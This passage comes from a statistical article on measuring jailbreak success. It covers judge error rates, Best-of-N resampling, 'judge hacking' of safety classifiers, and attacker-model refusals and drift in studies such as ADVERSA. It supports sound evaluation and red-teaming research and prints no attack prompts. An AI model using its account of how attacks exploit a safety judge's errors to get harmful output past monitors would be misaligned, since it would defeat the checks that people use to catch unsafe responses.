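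*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) handles such mixed responses differently. Its evaluator treats refusal as an intermediate signal and gives two scores to every response that is not a clear refusal. "Legitimization" measures whether the response endorses the harmful aim, and "enablement" measures whether it supplies usable help. The apologetic crane instructions could score low on legitimization and high on enablement.

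Some evidence suggests that dividing the judgment into parts helps. In Mu's comparison, the strongest evaluators were StrongREJECT and JADES. JADES splits the harmful request into smaller criteria and combines the scores. Both evaluators used the same underlying model as the other prompted evaluators, so their advantage came from the design of the evaluation. The HarmBench classifier remained competitive even though it gives only an overall verdict, so a judge can agree well with people without a detailed guide.

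JailMeter's approach is to remove irrelevant text before judging. Huang and colleagues argue that attacks leave "jailbreak noise" in the response, such as material from the attack's fictional setting, and that this noise misleads judges. JailMeter works in four steps:

1. One model call divides the response into short passages, which keeps disclaimers separate from instructions.
2. A second call selects the passages that bear on the original request.
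3. Two more calls rate the selection for relevance and conciseness, and the selection is revised until its combined score stops improving or a limit is reached.
4. A final call reads the request and the selected passages, and decides whether they amount to a complete answer.

The combined score in the third step is

quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

where β sets the penalty for leaving irrelevant text in. A response that merely sounds cooperative should leave little evidence for the final step, and a complete answer inside a story should survive the filtering.

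Huang and colleagues report 97.27% accuracy on 330 labelled cases, or 321 correct verdicts and 9 errors. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 95% to 99% if the cases were independent, but they are not fully independent because they all combine 60 harmful questions with 11 attack methods, so the real uncertainty is greater. All the responses came from one target, GPT-4o mini. The result is good evidence that JailMeter can apply its criterion to that model's responses, but the HarmBench classifier's record shows how much a judge's accuracy can change with new targets and attacks.

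Huang and colleagues left responses with phrases such as "I'm sorry" out of the test set, reasoning that most judges handle them easily. This makes the set harder in one way, because a judge gets no credit for recognising plain refusals. But it also excludes responses in which the target apologises and then complies, so we can't tell from the 97% whether JailMeter handles apologies better than other judges.

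The labels also follow JailMeter's own definition of success, which requires the target to understand the request and give a complete, clear and relevant answer. A partial answer counts as a failure even if it would help an attacker. The definition does not require factual accuracy, so a complete but deliberately false answer could count as a success. A judge could therefore score 97% on these cases without being able to detect the fake answers that Panfilov and colleagues describe.

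## How do judge errors distort a success rate and a comparison?

With one response per request, a judge's mistakes shift the measured success rate by an amount that depends on how often the attack really works. The same judge can therefore make the rate too high for one attack and too low for another.

Call the true success rate *a*. Out of *n* responses, *a* × *n* are real successes, and the judge flags a share of them equal to its TPR. The other (1 − *a*) × *n* are failures, and the judge flags a share of them equal to its FPR. Adding the two groups and dividing by *n* gives the rate that the judge will report on average:

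expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give this equation for jailbreak tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same one for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The equation can also be written as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *a*, so the reported rate changes linearly with *a*, from the FPR when the attack never works to the TPR when it always works.

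The table shows what a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 would report on 1,000 responses.

| True success rate | Real successes flagged | Failures flagged | Reported ASR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 10% | 0% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 11.6% | 16% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 18% | 50% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 540 | 40 | 58% | 93% |
| 100% | 900 | 0 | 90% | 100% |

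The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 50% and too low when it is above 50%. At 50%, the 50 false positives offset the 50 successes the judge missed. Lee and colleagues give a general formula for the true rate at which the errors cancel, which in the terms used here is false positive rate / (false positive rate + false negative rate).

The same judge can have very different crossovers on different sets of responses. On the responses that Gao used, the HarmBench classifier had an FPR of 16% and missed about 3% of successes, so its crossover was 86%. On the GCG responses that Wan and colleagues labelled, it had an FPR of 0.6% and missed 44% of successes, so its crossover was about 1.4%. The classifier would therefore overstate most success rates on responses like the first set and understate nearly all success rates on responses like the second.

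### When attacks rarely work

At a true rate of 2%, 98 of the 116 responses the judge flags are failed attacks. A perfect TPR would raise precision only from 16% to 17%, because there are just 20 successes to find. For half of the flagged responses to be real successes, the FPR would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8%.

The FPR also sets a minimum score. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones. If the 37.9% rate held for a system that never gave a hazardous response, that system would still score about 38%. A system that refused plainly would probably score lower, since plain refusals are easier to judge than the odd formats that jailbreaks produce. MLCommons tuned the evaluator to miss few hazards, knowing that this tends to raise false positives. It warns against treating the absolute rates as precise estimates.

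A high floor in the reported success rate makes a defence look less effective than it is. Suppose a defence cuts the true success rate from 10% to 2%. With the judge in the table, the reported rate falls only from 18% to 11.6%, so the defence appears to stop 36% of the successful attacks when it actually stops 80%.

The improvement is also harder to establish statistically. The gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 6.4, and the false positives add chance variation to both scores. If the developer tests the two versions on separate random samples of requests, it needs about three and a half times as many requests as it would with a perfect judge to reach the same level of significance.

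### When a shared judge keeps the ranking

The defence still looks better than no defence, because the judge made errors at the same rates on both versions. Subtracting one version's equation from the other's removes the floor:

reported difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to choose a judge for comparing models. The multiplier, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for guessing, and negative for a judge that is more likely to flag a failure than a success. A shared judge therefore keeps the true ranking on average if J is positive and both error rates are the same for every target. Chance can still reverse the order in a single test, especially when the true rates are close.

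When a judge's J is zero, the measured success rates don't reflect differences in the true rates. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a result from Mei and colleagues in which AdvBench's word matcher gave one jailbreak a success rate of 0% on every model, while BabyBLUE gave it up to 43%, even on GPT models. A judge that flags nothing has a TPR and an FPR of zero, and therefore a J of zero, so it cannot show which models are more vulnerable.

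The judge with the lower J can have the higher plain accuracy. In an example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 labelled responses in a safety test were violations, a true rate of 8.3%.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 76% | 57% |
| FPR | 15% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Reported rate | 19.6% | 11.6% |

Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A. A true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as 6.1 points under Judge A and 4.9 under Judge B. However, Judge B's reported rate is much closer to the true rate, so Judge B is better for estimating the rate itself. Judge A's extra false positives also add chance variation, which reduces its advantage in comparisons. When both models have true rates near 8.3%, the ratio of the reported gap to chance variation is almost the same for both judges.

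Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 comparisons. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, which orders judges exactly as J does, picked the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. They drew each judge's TPR and FPR at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing. The benefit of using balanced accuracy could differ among the judges that a tester would seriously consider.

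### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

The ranking of targets can be wrong if the judge's error rates differ between them. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second.

These figures determine the error rates. When the true rate is one half, TPR + FPR = 2 × reported rate, and TPR − FPR = 2 × accuracy − 1. The difference is 0.60 for both systems. The sum is 0.92 for the first system, so its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16. The sum is 1.20 for the second, so its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30.

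| Per 100 responses | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes flagged | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Failures flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| False negatives + false positives | 12 + 8 = 20 | 5 + 15 = 20 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

Accuracy depends on the total number of errors, but the bias in the reported rate depends on false positives minus false negatives. With 20 errors in these 100 responses, the reported rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

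Matching the judge's J across targets would not help either. J is 0.60 for both systems here, yet the judge scores the second system 14 points higher at any given true rate. The first system's true rate would have to be more than 23 points higher than the second's before the judge ranked it as less safe.

For any two targets, the difference between their reported rates has three parts:

ASR₁ − ASR₂ = (TPR₁ − FPR₁) × (*a*₁ − *a*₂) + (TPR₁ − TPR₂) × *a*₂ + (FPR₁ − FPR₂) × (1 − *a*₂)

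The measured difference between two targets has three parts. The first is the true difference, reduced by the judge's errors. The other two arise when the judge's error rates differ between the targets, and the ranking stays correct if they are too small to outweigh the first. When attacks rarely work, nearly all of the distortion from unequal error rates comes from the FPR. Suppose two targets have true rates of 4% and 2%, and the judge's TPR is 90% on both. If its FPR is 5% on the first and 8% on the second, the measured rates are 8.4% and 9.6%, so the safer target looks worse.

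*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows a reversal of this kind on exam questions. The questions aren't about safety, but they have an answer key, so the true scores don't depend on human raters. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. As judges, Mistral Large scored Gemma 3 lower than Qwen by 12.7 points, and Gemma 4 31B scored it lower by 11.5 points. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen.

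The 95% confidence intervals for both reversed gaps excluded zero, so more questions would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain. The two judges also agreed on the wrong ranking. On maths questions, Gemma's true lead was only 0.3 points, but both judges put Qwen ahead by about 4 points. The evidence that J differed between the models on these questions was inconclusive, so a tester who checked only J could have missed the problem.

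### Cases from jailbreak tests

The documented cases in jailbreak research involve older models. Andriushchenko and colleagues, in a study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, found that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm. They rarely saw such false positives on other models, so a comparison without manual checks would have made Claude 2.1 look less safe than it was.

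A defence can cause the same problem. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding by Hughes and colleagues that judges had a higher FPR on models with circuit breakers. This defence trains a model to produce meaningless text when it would otherwise give a harmful answer. If a judge mistakes some of that text for compliance, the score understates the defence's benefit.

The study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that reported the Claude 2.1 errors also compares another pair of Claude models, and their order depends on the judge. The success rates were 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. If each judge had a positive J and its error rates were the same on both models, both judges should have produced the same order, on average. At least one judge probably had different error rates on the two models, although chance or different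 success criteria could also have contributed.

Human review changed the result of a comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 paper in which Guan and colleagues tested both models on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. With an automated judge, o1 responded safely to 87.5% of them and Claude to 78.9%, a statistically significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.004). After human review, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (*p* ≈ 0.38).

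The automated judge overstated the attack success rate by 4.5 points for o1 and 11.1 points for Claude. If its error rates were the same for both models, its errors could shrink the true gap between them but could not widen it on average. The gap instead grew from 2 points to 8.6, which suggests that the judge made false positives more often on Claude's responses. The exact figures are uncertain because Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated results by counting pixels on a published chart. They also say that larger internal tests support the paper's overall findings.

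Judge errors can distort a comparison even when the targets are closely related. Beyer and colleagues compared two judges on four models derived from Mistral 7B, and the gap between the success rates they produced still varied considerably from model to model. The same problem could affect tests of defences, which usually compare a model with a modified version of itself.

Response length may also cause the same judge to have different error rates on a target that writes long responses and one that writes short ones. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that the length effect in HarmBench reflects a real change in safety, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless. They think it more plausible that the judge's error rates change with length.

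A tester can look for such differences by labelling responses from each target separately. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses 600 human-labelled responses to break down its judge's false positive and false negative rates by target and by type of harm. It calls the breakdown preliminary and gives a confidence interval for each target's rates. The intervals are useful because dividing 600 labels this way leaves few for any one rate. MLCommons instead compares every system with a fixed reference under the same evaluator, so that errors common to both partly cancel. It acknowledges that errors may vary between systems, attacks and hazards, in which case the cancellation is incomplete.

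### Comparing attacks

The same equation applies when a tester compares two attacks on one target. Some attacks add strings of meaningless characters to the request, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that these attacks may produce more of the confused responses that judges wrongly flag. They mention one jailbreak study whose judge flagged responses consisting only of an unknown-word or end-of-text symbol. That study's researchers filtered these responses out, but less obvious nonsense could still raise one attack's score above another's.

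In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes many attempts per request, had the highest success rate before the adjustment and the lowest after it.

The adjustment removes false positives but does not restore the successes that the judge missed. With one response per request, ASR × precision equals TPR × *a*, so the adjusted scores rank attacks correctly only if the judge's TPR is similar for all of them. Schwinn and colleagues could not check this, because their raters saw only responses that a judge had flagged. Their results are good evidence that false positives inflated Best-of-N's score, but weaker evidence that it was the least effective attack.

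## What happens when an attack gets many attempts?

Best-of-N fell from first place to last after the precision adjustment, and its large budget helps explain why. Over thousands of attempts, the target is more likely to comply at least once, but the judge is also more likely to mark a failed attempt as a success. An any-of-*k* rate counts the request as broken in either case, even though only compliance shows a real weakness in the target.

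### One formula for real successes and false positives

Suppose a target has a probability *p* of giving a harmful response each time it receives a request, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p*), at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time. Safety tests should measure this risk, because anyone who gets a refusal from a chatbot can ask again. The risk also appears in manually verified results from Hughes and colleagues, cited by Beyer and colleagues, in which collecting many responses was enough to break a model, sometimes without any change to the request.

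False positives accumulate by the same formula, with the FPR in place of *p*. If a target never gives a harmful response and the judge has an FPR of 1%, the judge will still flag at least one of 100 independent responses 63% of the time, and the request will count as broken. The reported rate is the same as for the target that really fails one time in a hundred.

The table shows how often a request that the target never answers harmfully would count as broken.

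| FPR per response | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.6% | 0.6% | 6% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Wan and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.6% for the HarmBench classifier on GCG responses, which is very low compared with other published audits. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* flagged 37.9% of safe responses. At that rate, if a model gave five independent safe responses to each request, the evaluator would wrongly flag at least one response for 91% of requests.

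Missed successes matter less as attempts increase, because the judge has to catch only one. If 5% of responses are harmful and the judge catches half of them with no false positives, the measured success rate for a single attempt is 2.5% instead of 5%. For 100 attempts, the measured rate is 92% instead of 99%.

When a judge makes both kinds of error, the chance that it flags any one response is given by the single-attempt equation, *q* = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*). If *p* is the same for every request, the measured any-of-*k* rate is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so a judge that understates the single-attempt rate also understates the any-of-*k* rate. If *p* differs between requests, a judge can understate the single-attempt rate and overstate the any-of-*k* rate. Suppose a target always gives a harmful answer to a fifth of the requests and never to the rest. Both true rates are 20%, but a judge with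 a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% would report a single-attempt rate of about 17% and an any-of-100 rate of about 71%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar limit in systems that keep generating programs until one passes a set of automatic tests. Some faulty programs pass, and further attempts do not make a faulty program less likely to pass, so more computing cannot raise accuracy above a certain level.

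If an attack stops at the first flagged response and its attempts are independent, the chance that the flag is correct equals the judge's precision on single responses, whether the limit is ten attempts or 10,000. If 0.1% of responses are real successes and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, its precision is about 8%. With enough attempts, the attack will appear to succeed on every request, but only about one in twelve of the flagged responses will be real successes.

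Requiring two flags before counting a request as broken reduces the problem. With an FPR of 1% and 100 independent responses, the chance of two or more false positives is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 26%

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100 independent attempts, even when the target never fails. Requiring two flags before counting the attack as a success lowers that chance to 26%, and requiring three lowers it to 8%. Stricter rules also discard real but rare successes. If the target fails 1% of the time and the judge is perfect, requiring two flags instead of one lowers the chance of counting a success from 63% to 26%. The two-flag rule works best when real successes are much more common than false positives. If the judge flags 5% of the responses to a request, it will flag at least two among 100 responses 96% of the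 time.

### When errors cluster by request

These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent, which is unlikely. A target may give much the same empty answer each time it receives the same request, and a judge that flags one such answer will probably flag the next. Schwinn and colleagues found that judge accuracy varies widely between requests, which also suggests that the errors are not independent.

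The rows below differ only in how the judge's errors are spread. In every row, the judge has an average FPR of 1% and evaluates 100 responses to each unbroken request.

| How the errors are spread | Requests with at least one flag | Requests with at least two flags |
|---|---|---|
| Every response has a 1% chance | 63% | 26% |
| The chance varies smoothly between requests | 50% | 25% |
| 10% chance on one request in ten, none on the rest | 10% | 10% |
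| Certain on one request in a hundred, none on the rest | 1% | 1% |

When false positives cluster on the same requests, fewer unbroken requests count as broken, but the two-flag rule is also less effective because a request with one false positive usually has several. A tester cannot tell from an average FPR which row applies, and would need human labels for several responses to the same request.

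The row with smooth variation uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the same distribution for real differences between requests. It gives each request its own success probability and estimates the curve's two parameters, α and β, from test results. The expected any-of-*N* rate is then

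1 − B(α, β + *N*) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. With α = 1, β = 99 and *N* = 100, this comes to 1 − 99/199, or 50%. The results that go into the model are judge verdicts, so a forecast for a larger number of attempts would include the judge's false positives as well.

Differences between requests also explain why a single-attempt rate cannot predict an any-of-*k* rate. Suppose two targets both have a single-attempt rate of 20%. The first always answers the same fifth of the requests and never answers the others, so its any-of-*k* rate is 20% for any *k*. The second has a 20% chance of answering each request on every attempt, so its any-of-*k* rate is almost 100% after 49 attempts.

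### The 89% and 31% success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, GCG and Generation Exploitation. GCG ran a 500-step search for each request, then collected a single response to the final prompt, and its success rate was 31%. Generation Exploitation left each request unchanged and collected eight responses under each of 49 generation settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful and the judge assessed that one, which gave a success rate of 89%.

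GCG's 31% success rate estimates how often one response succeeds, while Generation Exploitation's 89% comes close to estimating how often at least one of 392 responses does. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the 58-point gap alone is little evidence that Generation Exploitation is the stronger attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a more consistent comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using prompts from different steps of its search.

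They also tested whether the generation settings made the target less safe, as the original study had claimed. On 100 requests, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the any-of-49 rate varied much more. Under some settings, many requests that had almost no chance of success gained a small one, while others became less likely to succeed. The average barely changed, but over 49 attempts those small chances added up to a large chance of at least one success.

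Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many attempts they received. With their StrongREJECT-style judge and Vicuna as the target, an attack that rewrites the request led one based on nested fiction by 32 points. The rewriting attack had five searches and up to 25 responses from the target, while the fiction attack had one response. When both could submit at most five responses, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the number of responses alone. The comparison used 50 requests and no significance test, so the exact gaps are also uncertain.

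Giving attacks the same number of attempts does not always make a comparison fair. Some attacks do a lot of computing before they send a single prompt, while others send thousands of prompts that each take little computing. Beyer and colleagues point out that a provider may notice many nearly identical requests more easily. They want studies to separate single-attempt from many-attempt results and to compare attacks at a fixed budget or a fixed success rate.

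The label "Top-1" can refer to different calculations. Chouldechova and colleagues found one study that used it for the share of requests on which at least one version of an attack succeeded, and another that used it for the success rate of the most successful version across all requests. If ten versions each succeed on a different tenth of the requests, the rate is 100% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

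Reporting the best single version adds its own upward bias when the tester uses the same requests to choose it and to score it. Suppose 50 versions all have a true success rate of 10%, and a tester tries each on 100 requests. The best one will score about 17% by chance alone. On a new set of requests, it would score about 10%.

### Repeating the plain request

If many attempts raise any attack's score, an attack that gets many attempts should have to beat the plain request repeated as often. Chouldechova and colleagues applied this standard to a large study of 17 jailbreak methods. That study gave the attacks about 50 attempts per request but judged each plain request on a single response, which produced a baseline of 31% on Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models it tested. When Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 responses to each of the same 160 plain requests, at least one response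 counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best published attack had scored 88%, with a margin of 4 points, and many of the others had scored below 60%.

The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the remaining gap does not measure a difference between methods. The 83% may also overestimate real harm, because some of the 160 requests were harmless to answer and Chouldechova and colleagues assumed a perfect judge for this part of their argument. If the judge's errors were independent, an FPR of about 3.5% could produce an any-of-50 rate of 83% on a target that never gave a harmful response. There is no reason to think all of these successes were false, but someone would have to read the flagged responses to find out how many were.

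Nguyen and colleagues show how much the result can depend on the judge. In their main benchmark, none of their three judges recorded a success on Llama 2 7B for the 50 unchanged requests. They then collected 100 responses to each request. The any-of-100 rate was 100% with word matching and 50% with the StrongREJECT-style judge. The responses included incoherent and unrelated text, which word matching often accepts. The 50% rate is more plausible, but an FPR of only 0.7% could produce it without any real successes, and nobody had measured that judge's FPR on these responses.

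### How much of a many-attempt score is real?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* can address this more directly because it has human labels for flagged responses. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, and also calculated how likely it was that at least one of several flagged responses to a request was actually harmful. For Best-of-N, a single flag gave very little confidence that the response was harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first.

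In their labelled set as a whole, 22% of the flagged responses were real successes. If flags were independent, the chance of at least one real success would be 22% with one flagged response, 71% with five and 92% with ten. But if the target never gives a harmful answer to a request, every flag is false, however many there are. Collecting flags is therefore most useful when a person reads the flagged responses. Beyer and colleagues recommend this screening wherever possible, especially for attacks with many attempts. Reviewers can stop at the first confirmed success for each request, which limits the work. Beyer and colleagues add that human reviewers may also produce false positives, which would accumulate over many responses.

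For *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) had people check 400 flagged responses. They found that false positives often affected repeated sampling less than the single-response baseline.

The two studies appear to disagree because they corrected their scores differently. One multiplied by precision, which treats each request as if it had only one flagged response. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of a request's flagged responses was real. For a request with five flags, each with a 54% chance of being real, the first method gives 54% and the second gives 98%. The 98% assumes that the judge's errors are independent, so it is too high if the judge tends to repeat its errors on the same requests.

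Raters in the 2025 study also confirmed a larger share of the flagged responses, 59% in the single-response baseline and 54% in repeated runs that had produced only one flag, compared with 22% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Both studies used StrongREJECT to flag responses, and the 2025 raters followed the stricter StrongREJECT guidelines, so neither the judge nor the human criterion explains the higher precision. The number of attempts might explain it. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and a few false positives among thousands of failed attempts can easily outnumber the real successes. When the target complies often enough to produce several real successes, one or two false positives make little difference.

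### Selecting the judge's errors and searching for them

Best-of-N generates so many responses that some false positives get through, even though it does not look for weaknesses in the judge. Schwinn and colleagues call this "implicit judge hacking". They use "explicit judge hacking" for GCG-REINFORCE, which feeds the judge's verdicts back into its search, so a prompt that produces a false positive can guide the search just as well as one that produces a real success. They stress that neither attack was designed to exploit the judge.

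With random attempts, the false positive rate per response stays roughly the same and only the number of responses grows. A search can also raise the rate. If it found prompts that increased the rate from 1% to 20%, nearly every unbroken request would receive at least two false flags in 100 responses, so the two-flag rule would give almost no protection.

So far, there is little evidence that this happens by accident. Schwinn and colleagues followed several attacks as their searches progressed and found that human ratings of harmfulness stayed largely flat. They suggest that the searches may be optimizing for noise in the judge's scores. But if a search were learning to exploit the judge, the judge's scores should rise while human ratings stayed flat, and the judge's scores did not rise consistently. The human raters also saw only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which would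 hide much of any change in harmfulness.

Their grouping of attacks also has a problem. They place PAIR with direct prompting and GCG under "No Judge Hacking", and write that these methods work independently of judge feedback. But they describe PAIR as using an attacker model to refine the prompt with feedback from the target and a safety judge. If their version worked that way, PAIR is not a clean baseline for attacks without judge influence.

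Nguyen and colleagues used the same underlying model, Qwen3-30B, to judge PAIR's rounds and to give one set of final verdicts. Sharing the model did not obviously inflate PAIR's score. Its average success rate was 21% with that final judge and 46% with a separate fine-tuned classifier, although the two apply different criteria.

One precaution is to have one model select a response for each request and a second model judge only that response. The second model then makes one judgment per request, so its errors cannot accumulate over hundreds of attempts. If its false positive rate were 1% and its errors were independent of the first model's, it would flag 1% of unbroken requests instead of 63%.

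In practice, the chosen response is the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, and the features that raised its rating may also mislead the final judge. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared using a separate scorer with using a single judge for both selection and final judging, the separate scorer lowered the success rate only modestly. The scorer and the judge had the same kind of training, so the small difference could mean that most of the chosen responses were real successes, or that both models made the same mistakes. Checking a random sample of responses would not settle this, because the success rate depends on the few that are selected. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects responses and combines verdicts.

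## What errors does the attacker model add?

A judge can assess only the responses that the attacker gets from the target. If the attacker never finds a weakness, the measured success rate will be zero even with a perfect judge, the same as for a safe target. Reviewers can catch a false positive by reading the flagged response, but they have nothing to read when the attacker never sends the attack that would have worked. The attacker can also raise the score by asking for something milder than the original request.

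### Attackers that refuse

Models with safety training often decline to write attacks. In preliminary runs for *ADVERSA*, GPT-4 refused about 85% of the requests to write one. The target receives nothing on such a turn, so a program that counts every turn without a success as a failed attack gives the target credit for resisting attacks it never faced. If the attacker refuses a share *f* of its turns and a share *s* of the attacks it does send succeed, then

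reported rate = (1 − *f*) × *s*

With *f* at 85%, a target that gives in to 40% of real attacks would have a reported rate of 6%.

Extra attempts make up for the attacker model's refusals only if the refusals fall at random. Suppose each attack has an independent 5% chance of success and the attacker gets 20 turns per request. At least one attack succeeds on 64% of requests if the attacker never refuses, and on about 40% if it refuses half its turns at random. Doubling the number of turns would recover most of that loss. But if the attacker refuses every turn on half of the requests, the rate is 32%, and no number of extra turns can raise it above 50%. Real refusals probably cluster like this, because safety training makes some subjects much more likely to trigger a refusal than others.

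Excluding the requests that the attacker refuses can also bias the measured success rate. Suppose an attacker refuses 20 of 100 requests and succeeds on 16 of the other 80. Its success rate is 16% if refusals count as failures and 20% if they are excluded. Had it tried all 100, the rate could have been anywhere from 16% to 36%. The 20% figure is a fair estimate only if the refused requests resemble the others, and an attacker is most likely to refuse the ones that look most harmful.

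Technical faults can look like refusals or failed attacks. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs in which language models tried to break into a vulnerable computer system. In their first draft, the researchers mixed up provider errors, such as overloaded servers, with the attackers' own refusals and failures, and they later reclassified the runs. Their program also did not retry after an overload error, so Claude's reported completion rate as an attacker is lower than it would have been without those errors.

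### Fifteen conversations in ADVERSA

*ADVERSA* used a Llama 3.1 70B model fine-tuned to write attacks, to avoid refusals by the attacker. It ran one conversation for each combination of five harmful goals and three targets. In each round the attacker wrote a message, the target replied, and three judges scored the reply from 1 to 5. The attacker saw the replies but not the scores, so it could not adapt its messages to the judges' mistakes. A conversation ended when the median score reached 4, when the attacker refused twice in a row, or after ten rounds.

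| Target | Conversations with a jailbreak | 95% confidence interval | Rounds | Attacker refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% | 32 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 1% to 72% | 41 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 5 | 1% to 72% | 42 | 0 |

Even the fine-tuned attacker refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini. The paper reports this as 3 of Gemini's 10 possible attack turns, which appears to be a mistake. The five conversations with Gemini could run to ten rounds each and averaged 8.2, which makes 41 turns. The attacker therefore refused on about 7% of its turns against Gemini, not 30%.

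The paper warns that the attacker's refusals make Gemini look more resistant than it is. The effect was probably small, because the two affected conversations still contained eight and nine attacks. One suggested cause, which matters more for other tests, is that the wording of Gemini's refusals triggered what remained of the attacker's own safety training. If so, the attacker's refusal rate depends on the target, and one target can look safer than another because of how it phrases its replies.

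The study is too small to rank the three targets. A single conversation changes a target's rate by 20 points, and the attacker's messages vary by chance, so another run could change the order. The author, an independent researcher, had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them.

### Losing the goal in a long conversation

Earlier runs of *ADVERSA* allowed 30 turns. After about 15, the attacker gradually dropped its goal and copied the target's friendly tone, and between turns 20 and 30 it was thanking the target for its insights. *ADVERSA* calls this attacker drift and attributes it to the attacker's training on single messages, whereas the target's polite prose makes up more and more of what the attacker reads as a conversation grows.

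A judge will correctly score turns without a real attack as failed attacks, so the target seems to withstand 30 turns of attack when it faced only about 15. If each real attack had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 71% of conversations with 30 real attacks, but in only 46% of those with 15. Turns in one conversation are not independent, so the actual drop could be larger or smaller.

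For the main test, the author cut the conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker to keep to its goal. In conversations without a jailbreak, scores settled at 1 or 2 by rounds 6 to 10. The author considers this consistent with targets becoming more resistant under repeated pressure, but the attacker's messages may instead have grown weaker. The average score per round would also have fallen simply because all four jailbreaks happened in the first two rounds and ended their conversations, leaving only conversations without a jailbreak in the later averages. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to rate the attacker's messages as well as the target's replies.

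### Skill and number of attempts

An attacker that never refuses and never loses its goal may still lack the skill to find a weakness. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this with 22 attackers and 29 targets. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals would not affect the comparison. They tested each pair on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and the HarmBench classifier judged every response. For each pair, they kept the highest success rate among four kinds of attack.

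An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on the MMLU-Pro exam. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores. If *A* and *T* are the shares of exam questions that the attacker and the target answer correctly, then

gap = ln(*A* / (1 − *A*)) − ln(*T* / (1 − *T*))

and the median fit across targets is

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

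For a target that scores 62% on the exam, the curve predicts a success rate of 9% with an attacker that scores 40% and 31% with an attacker that scores 62%, about what the best attacker in the study scored. If the curve holds that far, an attacker that scored 80% would succeed 68% of the time.

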